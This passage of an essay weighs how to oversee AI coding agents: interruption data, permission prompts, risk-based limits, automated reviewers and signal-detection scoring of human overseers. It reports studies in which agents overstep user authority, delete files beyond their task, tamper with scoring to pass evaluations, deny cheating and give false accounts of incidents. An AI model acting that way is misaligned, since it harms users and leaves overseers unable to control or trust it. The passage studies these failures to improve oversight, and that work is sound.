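
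Users' reasons for interrupting don't resolve this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. Another 7% came from users who had received enough help to carry on alone, 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their minds about what they wanted. The 32% probably includes most of the errors that users caught, along with ordinary additions to the instructions. The published breakdown also combines beginners and experienced users, so it doesn't show whether the experienced users' interruptions were better targeted.

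Anthropic offers other explanations for the trends. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. At the time of the study, the product also started everyone in a mode that asked for approval, which would make new users look cautious whatever they thought. Beginners may also interrupt less because they can refuse a bad action at the prompt. Anyone who reaches 750 sessions is a keen user, who may have been more willing than most from the start to let the agent run.

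The company also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. This matters for the claim that people learn by use. A programmer finds out within seconds when an agent breaks a test, but someone whose agent drafts contracts may not discover for years which clause they should have refused. In the meantime, the absence of problems will feel like evidence that their oversight is working.

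Anthropic advises policymakers not to mandate particular ways of overseeing agents yet. It expects that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and it would prefer policymakers to ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. This advice is convenient for a company that sells agents, but it is consistent with the invented figures in the earlier table, where the novice's approvals cost more than no check at all. However, effective monitoring depends partly on being able to recognize a bad action, so the advice is a case against compulsory prompts but not against tests of skill.

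### Why people approve

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer permission prompts, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Much of what they found supports letting users choose. Respondents considered the context of an action as well as its type. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than do anything else, and over 80% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment or had clearly bounded access. About two-thirds were less willing when a request did not fit the task, and 56.1% would never give an agent full administrator rights.

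The user is often best placed to know whether an action fits the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. This is overreach, meaning the agent did more than the user had asked, although it broke no permission rule. Someone who didn't know about the request would have had trouble seeing anything wrong.

Fewer than half of the same respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while a third said they skim them and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, describing a job due in three hours, said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. All of this is self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true decline in care is larger.

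They therefore warn designers of permission settings not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference or as evidence of growing trust, because a person who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired, in a hurry or acting from habit. The warning also applies to the "always allow" button. An overseer who presses it at the fortieth prompt of the afternoon might not defend that choice the next morning.

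Preferences also vary widely between people. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models sorted the 1,535 answers onto a five-level scale, and two researchers checked a sample. In 74% of the answers, the AI could at most produce work that took effect only after the developer approved it. In another 10%, the AI could go ahead unless the developer vetoed it, and in 16% it needed hardly any human involvement.

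This figure is compatible with a quarter of Claude Code sessions starting in bypass mode. The two figures come from different groups of people, and a developer can let an agent run every command without asking and still read the finished code before it goes live. Users who turn off the prompts may have only moved their sign-off to the end, which is reasonable for code on a separate branch but much less so for a migration on the live database.

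Choudhuri and colleagues then looked at who was willing to make the sign-off optional.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in the odds of making sign-off optional |
|---|---|
| Tolerance for risk | up 46% |
| Experience with AI tools | up 29% |
| Mental effort the task demands | up 20% |
| Personal identification with the task | down 22% |
| Experience of building software | no detectable effect |

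Perhaps the best statistical support for user choice comes from a related model of how much autonomy people would accept. All the measured factors together explained about 7% of the variation in the answers, and allowing for lasting differences between individuals raised this to about 49%. People facing the same kind of work differ widely in how much autonomy they want an agent to have, so a single setting is bound to annoy many of them.

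The factors behind developers' willingness to grant autonomy are less reassuring. They were tolerance for risk, familiarity with the tools, how taxing the work was and how much the developers cared about it. Years of building software were not on the list, though they might be expected to matter if willingness followed the ability to catch mistakes. Even that is uncertain, because an expert can safely watch a freer agent but also sees more to worry about. Years in a job are also a crude measure of skill, as the experts who scored zero in Ma and colleagues' study suggest. The effect of demanding work is worrying too, because people under strain probably have the least attention to spare for monitoring.

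### Learning a preference and measuring a skill

Setting one mode for a whole session is clumsy, since the same person may want close control over one folder and almost none over another. Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns from the developer's decisions when to ask. They first surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years' experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up.

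Hedwig first compares each proposed action with fixed rules that the developer has written, such as never writing to the folder of live settings. It then describes the action with 13 numbers. These include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security, how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions, and how confident the model is. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes or a no, turns the numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

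score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃))

Each *x* is one of the 13 numbers, and each *w* is a learned weight. After every decision, Hedwig adjusts the weights so that actions like the approved ones score closer to 1 and actions like the refused ones score closer to 0. In Shukla and colleagues' demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a summary afterwards, and those below 0.20 made the agent stop and ask. The developer can inspect these settings and withdraw trust from one area of the code while keeping it in the others.

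So far Shukla and colleagues have tested Hedwig only on invented developers. They trained it on 20 made-up decisions by a cautious developer and 20 by a permissive one, then gave it two small programming tasks involving 11 changes. Hedwig checked in six times for the cautious developer and four times for the permissive one. An AI judge, given a description of what each developer wanted, rated four check-ins as right for the cautious developer and none for the permissive one. Hedwig's six check-ins for the cautious developer included all four of those, while Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, raised two of them. Because this was a single run with no real users, it shows little more than that Hedwig can pick up a difference in preferences.

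Even the judge's standard was what each developer would want to see. Systems of this kind learn how much a person wants an agent to ask, not how skilled the person is at overseeing it. A record of someone's choices shows that preference, but measuring skill also requires knowing which choices were right.

The hypothetical permissive developer approved 19 of 20 actions. Suppose both people at the shop review the same 20 migrations, one of which is faulty, and each approves 19. The specialist rejects the faulty one, while the new programmer approves it and rejects a sound one because it contains an unfamiliar command.

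| | Specialist | New programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Hit rate | 100% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | about 5% |

In the test, Hedwig inferred from an approval rate of at least 90% that a developer wanted fewer check-ins, so it would infer the same about both people. Its weights would then make things worse for the new programmer, because it would learn to ask more often about scripts like the sound one they refused and less often about scripts like the faulty one they approved. Hedwig also records whether the project's tests pass, but this is evidence about the agent's work, not the person checking it. A system by Wu and colleagues that predicts people's data-access decisions partly from their earlier ones has the same limitation.

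Supporters of user choice can accept all of this. If the person who chooses a setting also bears the losses, the choice deserves respect whatever their skill, so the new programmer should be free to risk ruining their own hobby project. This argument doesn't extend to the shop's database, because it contains the phone numbers of customers who never agreed to the risk.

Users might also choose better if they knew how often they catch errors. A coding agent could occasionally include a harmless planted error among its prompts, tell the user privately how many they had caught, and leave the setting to them. A new programmer who learned that they stop one bad migration in ten might decide to send future migrations to the specialist. But they might also carry on as before. In Yan's experiment, people's own standing rules blocked less overreach than approving each action did, which is a reason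 not to count on users choosing well.

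## The case for the same limits for everyone, set by the risk of the action

Supporters of the third position want an agent's limits to depend on the action, chiefly on whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it could do. Anyone can miss a bad migration when they are tired or in a hurry, and the shop loses the same phone numbers whoever approved it. Supporters also want software to enforce the limits, so that safety does not rely on the new programmer choosing well or the specialist staying alert. For instance, before an agent deletes a column from the live database, the system could look for a recent backup and refuse to go on without one, whoever is overseeing the agent.

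A rule like this also protects the shop from the specialist's mistakes, since experts are prone to automation bias too. It works from a new employee's first day, and nobody has to design or take a test.

The limits are the same for every person but not for every action. The shop might set them like this.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Possible damage | Limit for everyone (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
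| Reformat a file of code | Yes, from version control | A few minutes' work | None |
| Run a migration on a copy of the database | Yes, by making a new copy | A few minutes' work | None |
| Add a column to the live database | Yes | A short interruption | Automatic backup first |
| Delete a column from the live database | Only from a backup | Every customer's phone number | Backup, then a second person's approval |
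| Send a text message to every customer | No | Complaints and lost customers | The agent may only write a draft |

These limits depend on *C*, the loss from a bad action in the earlier formula, and allow for the chance that *s*, the overseer's hit rate, is close to zero.

Restricting every action equally would make little sense, because most of the mistakes people report do little damage. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents of agents misbehaving from users' public posts. An AI model rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the posts. If the proportions are even roughly right, a few well-placed limits could prevent much of the worst harm, but someone must first work out which actions could cause it.

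### How organisations set the limits

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that the oil company ExxonMobil has added to its existing risk reviews. Reviewers rate each AI system's capability level, which is what it is technically able to do, and its allowed autonomy level, which is what the company permits it to do. The allowed autonomy level must not exceed the accountability that the company is prepared to accept. Zheng and colleagues compare the system to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval.

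| Allowed level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out one limited task when someone calls on it | Run the work and correct errors directly |
| A2 | Analyse and recommend | Make the decisions and take every action |
| A3 | Carry out work in several steps, with approval, a way to undo each step or some other protection | Supervise, and interrupt if necessary |
| A4 | Pursue a goal by its own plan, including steps that nobody can undo | Set the goal and limits beforehand, and deal with exceptions |
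| A5 | Make and carry out decisions within a policy | Set the policy and answer for the results |

The capability rating sets the highest level that reviewers may consider. They then look for a level whose risk the company can accept. They weigh the possible damage, whether people could reverse it, who would answer for a failure and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues expect most systems to stay between A1 and A3.

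How much autonomy an agent can have depends largely on whether its actions can be undone. A coding agent that saves its changes to version control can qualify for A3, because someone can restore the earlier code. Nobody can undo the effects of control commands that an agent sends to a chemical plant, however reliable the agent is.

ExxonMobil holds two of its systems one level below what they could do. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that use the same data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3, but it may only advise, partly because installing wrongly sized equipment at the bottom of a well is irreversible. Both cases show a company limiting autonomy according to risk, though Zheng and colleagues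 do not compare how much harm the systems would do at different levels.

A software team can set limits in a similar way for each class of work. In *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) want teams to write these limits down, keep them under version control and revise them as evidence comes in. Their example is an invented payments service with three classes of work.

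The first class is small updates to dependencies, the outside code libraries that a program relies on. The agent installs these alone because the team considers its automated tests and a vulnerability scanner a sufficient check.

Ordinary features, such as a new way to issue refunds, get an intermediate limit. The agent works alone but must stop and ask if the specification leaves something undecided. In the refund example, the specification requires the list of refunds to be split into pages but doesn't say how, and the existing code does it in two ways. The agent describes both options, an engineer replies in one line, and the team records the answer so that nobody has to ask again. When the agent finishes, a person reviews evidence that the feature meets the specification.

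Changes to authentication, the code that checks who is logging in, get the strictest limit. A person must approve the agent's plan before work starts and then review each step. The same limit applies to a programmer with ten years' experience of login systems and to a new hire.

Some months later, the team finds that dependency updates have run for a quarter without incident, but two authentication changes have raised serious questions. It relaxes the limit on dependency updates and keeps the one on authentication changes. Díaz and colleagues stress that these are "team decisions recorded in artifacts, not individual habits". Teammates can challenge a written decision, but they may never find out that one programmer has pressed "always allow".

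The example also shows how easily a team could misjudge the risk of a class of work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with a malicious dependency that quietly reads the user's private login key when the agent runs a routine build command. A team could miss a theft like this for a whole quarter, so having seen no incidents is weak evidence that dependency updates are safe. Risk-based limits depend on someone judging risk well, even though they avoid the need to measure people's skill.

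### When safety depends on the user

To find out how agents come to damage files, Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them GitHub issues. Of these, 158 described harm that someone had suffered, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

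How users reviewed the agent's actions was a contributing factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were on auto-approve, and in 31, the permission prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action (a few reports involved both). One prompt, for example, was for permission to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but anyone who approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

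The opaque prompts are strong evidence for limits that do not depend on the overseer, because an overseer's skill only helps when they can see what an action will do. Without opening the script, the shop's database specialist could judge that prompt no better than the new programmer could.

Noticing the damage quickly often didn't help either. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that showed when they became aware of it. But of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's whole home directory, because "~" is also the symbol for that directory. Even a user watching every step might not have had time to stop it.

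Overseers also can't count on the agent to tell them when something has gone wrong. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account of events. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far in which agents knowingly acted against users' intentions, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception.

Zhong and colleagues' figures can't show how often auto-approve leads to harm, because people post about the drive an agent wiped, not about the many uneventful sessions or the bad commands they refused. The reports also give supporters of software limits reason for caution. Faults in the program around the agent contributed to 218 of the reported incidents, about twice as many as user review did. Many products try to block dangerous commands by matching their text, which is unreliable because very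 different commands can have the same effect on a file.

Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system, YoloFS, that limits effects instead. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and it saves a snapshot after each command so the agent can return to an earlier state. It asks permission before the agent opens sensitive files, because a leak can't be undone. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and undid it themselves. In the other three, YoloFS still held the changes for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less.

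This would suit the shop well, at least for files. The new programmer and the specialist could both let the agent run and later see a list of changed files, instead of having to decipher a command. They would still have to recognise a bad change in that list, but it would do no harm while they asked somebody about it.

### A model that reviews actions in place of the user

In Claude Code's auto mode, another AI model decides whether to allow an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of manual prompts when the company introduced the mode. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tries to delete branches from a shared server, and the model blocks it because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

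By default, the model applies the same standard to the specialist's agent and the new programmer's agent, and its checks don't become less careful with repetition. When Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, or about nine.

With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases may also have been easier than average to recognise, because the sample includes only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, and so leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

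Even so, this is a good record for a reviewer that takes up nobody's time. With the invented figures from the earlier table, a reviewer with these error rates would reduce the time lost per action to about 1.7 minutes, from 3.25 with the specialist. But missing about one bad action in six is a lot when the action could destroy every customer's data. Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

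The company calls the mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip every prompt, but "arguably a regression" for those who check each action carefully. This partly supports the opposing case for matching autonomy to skill, because the same safeguard can make one person's work safer and another's riskier, depending on how well they would have checked the agent themselves.

### How much depends on the agent

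There are good reasons for a risk-based limit to differ between agents, even if it stays the same for every person. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and its older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

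Three models from one company range from 8% to 63%, so a buyer can learn little from the maker's name. Faisal also describes a case much like the shop's. An agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has found similar behaviour in earlier models. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. In the cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked.

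*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents exceed a user's instructions, which is not quite the same as cheating to finish a task. It begins with a user who asks an agent which emails she could delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already deleted some of them. A test that looked for harm would count this as safe because the deleted emails were only promotions, even though she had asked only for suggestions.

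Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases of overreach and developed them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. For each task, they wrote down what the user had asked for and which actions would go beyond it. They deliberately left those actions technically possible, and the agent could contact a simulated user at any time. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. Each combination attempted every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations. An AI model judged the runs. A person also checked 100 of them, and their verdicts on overreach matched in 97.

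Several results support setting limits outside the agent. Overall, agents overstepped at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%). In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference small enough to be chance. The shop therefore can't assume that an agent will hold back when the stakes are high. Checking that the job is done wouldn't help much either, because 1,209 of the 6,327 completed runs (19.1%) included overreach.

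Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the program and the type of task, but it doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, because the agents decided when to ask.

The two tests also rank agents differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate of the models mentioned above, but in Zhang and colleagues' matched tasks, GLM 5.3 exceeded its authority more often than Gemini in every condition. A shop that set its limits from a single published score could easily restrict the wrong agent.

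The program around the model may matter even more than the model. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several models inside four coding products on harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which the agent went beyond the request (*Overeager Coding Agents*). Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code with the permission checks off, but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. This does not seem to have made OpenHands less useful, since it completed 74.8% of tasks, averaged over the models, and Claude Code completed 69.9%, although Qu and colleagues excluded OpenHands runs that timed out. The products also differ in other ways, so permission design may not explain the whole gap.

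These rates don't predict how often an agent will overstep in an ordinary week, because the researchers chose tasks that tempt agents to go too far. *SNARE* (2026) also used such tasks, and found overreach in 19.51% of its harmless coding tasks. The comparisons are more useful than the absolute numbers, and they suggest that the shop could reduce its risk considerably by changing its agent or its settings, without testing or training anyone.

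### What uniform limits cost skilled users

The main objection is that a limit strict enough for the new programmer will slow the specialist down. If the shop forbids its agent to run migrations, the specialist loses about 1.7 minutes on each one (by the invented figures used earlier) for protection that only the new programmer needs.

People also tend to remove limits that get in their way. Rigid rules contributed to 130 of the 290 reports in Zhong and colleagues' study. Some products ran commands in a sandbox, which often blocked legitimate work such as building or testing a program. The product then offered to run the command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users switched the sandbox off completely. One person turned off a protection against deleting files so an agent could clear up some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

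Permission prompts can have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues found that people accept the risk of auto-approve to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. A strict limit that people turn off gives less protection than a looser one they leave on. The reports don't include these people's skill levels, so they are evidence that rigid limits drive users to remove protections, but not that experts are especially likely to do so.

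Supporters of uniform limits can reply that good limits should rarely get in anyone's way. Backups and held-back changes, like those in YoloFS, let both people work quickly and leave only a few irreversible actions in dispute. This is a better reply than saying that an employer can lock the settings, as GitHub now allows. Locking them doesn't save the specialist any time, and someone with the database password can still run the script by hand, without the agent or its limits.

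For those few actions, a uniform limit usually requires a person's approval, which helps only if that person can judge the action. Díaz and colleagues' strictest limit requires someone to approve the agent's plan, and they want teams to decide which roles answer which of the agent's questions. ExxonMobil restricts its oil-field system to giving advice partly because a human reviewer can catch a bad recommendation, and its reviewers are engineers who know the equipment. The shop can use the risk of an action to decide when deleting a column requires a second person's approval, but approval from another beginner will do little good.

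## Can skill at overseeing an agent be measured?

To choose a second approver who can judge a migration, the shop has to find out who has that skill, and the records it already keeps won't help much. Approval rates mostly show how often the agent is right, so the specialist and the new programmer could both have a rate of 95%. Accuracy, the share of an overseer's decisions that were correct, also depends heavily on how often the agent is right. When one action in a hundred is bad, someone who approves everything unread is 99% accurate, while a careful reviewer who catches the bad action but also stops two good ones is 98% accurate.

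### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Every proposed action looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Bad actions look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some bad migrations look routine and some sound ones look alarming. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average bad action and the average good one in the overseer's eyes. The criterion, *c*, is how suspicious an action must look before the overseer refuses it. Both come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

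d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the overseer can't tell good actions from bad. A positive *c* means the overseer leans towards approving, and a negative *c* towards refusing.

Suppose the specialist and two colleagues each review the same 100 actions, 20 of which are bad. The specialist stops 16 of the bad actions and 4 of the 80 good ones, for a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The z values are 0.84 and −1.64, so d′ is about 2.5 and *c* is 0.40.

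| Overseer | Bad actions stopped (of 20) | Good actions stopped (of 80) | Accuracy | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database specialist | 16 | 4 | 92% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Web designer | 16 | 40 | 56% | 0.8 | −0.42 |
| Second specialist | 19 | 16 | 83% | 2.5 | −0.40 |

A manager who counted only catches would rate the web designer as highly as the first database specialist. A manager who looked at accuracy would prefer the first database specialist to the second, although the two are equally able and the second only refuses more readily.

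The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A low d′ calls for training, a clearer prompt or a different person, while a badly placed criterion may need only a talk about costs. With the invented costs used earlier (1% of actions harmful, 1,000 minutes to repair each one, 5 minutes lost per false alarm), the best criterion is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)*b* ÷ *pC*] ÷ d′

which for the specialist is about −0.28. At that setting the same person would stop 94% of bad actions and 17% of good ones, and the cost per action would fall from 3.25 minutes to about 2.5. By these figures the specialist is a little too trusting. Even the web designer, whose accuracy would be only about 50% when so few actions are bad, would reduce the cost from 10 minutes with no check to about 5.5.

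The same arithmetic works for machines. Anthropic's reviewing model, which missed 17% of real overreach and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, has a d′ of about 3.6 and a *c* of about 0.85. This means it distinguishes overreach from harmless actions well and leans toward allowing actions.

These formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad actions, an assumption that *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes as typical of simple models. An agent's mistakes may not fit this assumption. If some are blatant and others nearly invisible, the curve for bad actions is wider, and d′ will change somewhat when the overseer becomes stricter without becoming more skilled.

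### What the score depends on besides the person

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to study how well people catch an AI system's errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Inaccuracy is easier to score, because scoring unfairness requires someone to first choose a standard of fairness that determines which outputs the overseer should have stopped. Overreach, where an agent does more than the user authorised, raises the same difficulty. Deleting the old phone-number column is a mistake only if the user wanted it kept, so whoever writes the test must decide what the user authorised before scoring overseers.

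Langer and colleagues also group the factors that influence d′ and *c* by whether they belong to the task, the system or the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a wider framework. In that framework, an overseer can notice a problem only if the relevant information is available and they detect it and interpret it correctly. To act on the problem, they must also be able to intervene, which includes having the authority, know-how and willingness, and an intervention must be feasible in the time available.

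A person can therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with judgment. If real prompts show only the name of the migration script, a test that displays the whole script will overstate how safe the shop is. A new programmer might recognise the fault in a running migration but not know how to stop it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. The shop could face the same risk if it asks for two signatures.

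The way an agent presents its work can also shift an overseer's criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this, but its five overseers were language models, so the result may not hold for people. The models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements, such as a price limit. They were always given the review that exposed the fault. The researchers varied how much of the agent's working accompanied each recommendation, and whether labels showed which restaurant each review was about.

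| Without labels on the reviews | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No working shown | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Detailed working shown | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |

The overseers' accuracy fell because they raised more false alarms about sound work, though they still caught almost all the mistakes. The effect was concentrated in three of the five models, and labelling the reviews considerably reduced their false alarms. Because the evidence against each mistake was always in plain view, the experiment can't show whether a polished account would help an agent hide a subtler one.

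Two studies offer some evidence on human overseers. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent leaves for its user to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on manipulative websites, attributes an improvement under human oversight to a conservative strategy in which people often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling to the end of a page. These people seem to have applied a stricter criterion for letting the agent continue, which would also have ended some tasks that were going well.

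A score therefore applies to a person using a particular display. The shop should test its overseers with the prompts they will actually see.

### Waiting for the agent to fail

Sixteen catches out of 20 is a hit rate of 80%, but with so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the specialist's d′ could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.2. In the earlier cost model, requiring an overseer's approval was better than a ban only if the overseer stopped at least about 63% of bad actions. Sixteen catches out of 20 are not enough to establish that, though the same hit rate over 40 bad actions just about would be. For the more dangerous actions, where the pass mark was 96%, an overseer would have to catch 74 bad actions in a row before the shop could be 95% confident that they had reached it.

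Good agents don't take bad actions that often. If 1% of actions are bad, an overseer has to review about 2,000 to see 20 bad ones. At 40 prompts a day, this takes 50 working days. If the actions are database migrations and the shop runs five a week, it takes nearly eight years. By then the agent, the database and probably the overseer will have changed.

Even then, someone would have to know which of the 2,000 actions were bad. If the overseer is the only check, the bad actions they approve go unnoticed until a customer complains. Planted-error tests avoid both problems because the tester chooses how many bad actions to include and knows which they are.

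### Baggage screening

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with fake threats. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious and immediately learn whether it was a projected image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

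In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to distinguish better screeners from worse ones. Reliability here is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them, rather than from luck in which images they were shown.

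| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Images needed per screener (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 125 |
| 0.8 | The recommended minimum when a score has consequences for someone | 214 |
| 0.9 | The ideal when a score has consequences | 481 |

Under a standard formula, if a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 0.82. The airport's figures suggest that a shop that took away people's permission based on 20 planted migrations would often be punishing them for bad luck.

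Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items, and the odds of finding one were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher. This result is the best evidence that a planted-error score measures more than skill at finding planted errors, though an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation in one set of data and none in another. Covert tests are also staged, and real bombs are too rare to check the scores against in the way that driving tests can be checked against crashes.

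The difficulty of the item mattered more than the skill of the screener. The odds of a find were 88% lower in the most complex covert tests than in the simplest. Two overseers' scores are therefore comparable only if their planted errors are about equally hard to spot, or if each overseer has seen enough of them for differences in difficulty to even out. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling a large amount of data and using a large, representative library of threats.

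A shop that copied the airport scheme would have the same problems with it. As the average hit rate rose past 90%, screeners' scores bunched together near the top, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at their job or had just got to know the images. Screeners at another airport judged about a third of the projections unrealistic, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this may undermine the system. Hit rates were also higher on projections than in covert tests, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

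The most serious gap is that the airport recorded no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Without that rate, d′ can't be calculated, and a screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%. An agent's overseer could also get a perfect score by refusing everything. The shop should therefore mix in migrations it knows to be sound and count how many the overseer stops.

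### Planted errors in AI-written work

Making convincing faults by hand is slow, but software can do some of it. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that planted bugs in code an AI model wrote for 917 students in a programming course at the University of Auckland. Whenever the code passed a set of hidden tests, the system prompted the same model for five versions with a realistic bug. It showed the student the first version that ran but failed the tests, or the original if none did. The students knew the code was likely to contain mistakes and could run the tests themselves, so the exercise taught repair and did not measure how often people notice a fault unprompted. But it shows that bugs can be planted automatically wherever tests already define what counts as correct. Permission prompts rarely come with such tests, so a specialist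 would have to check each planted migration.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring oversight skill. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a defect in two. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect that the checks missed in 28 of the 71 cases with a recorded outcome.

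| Python skill (self-rated) | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
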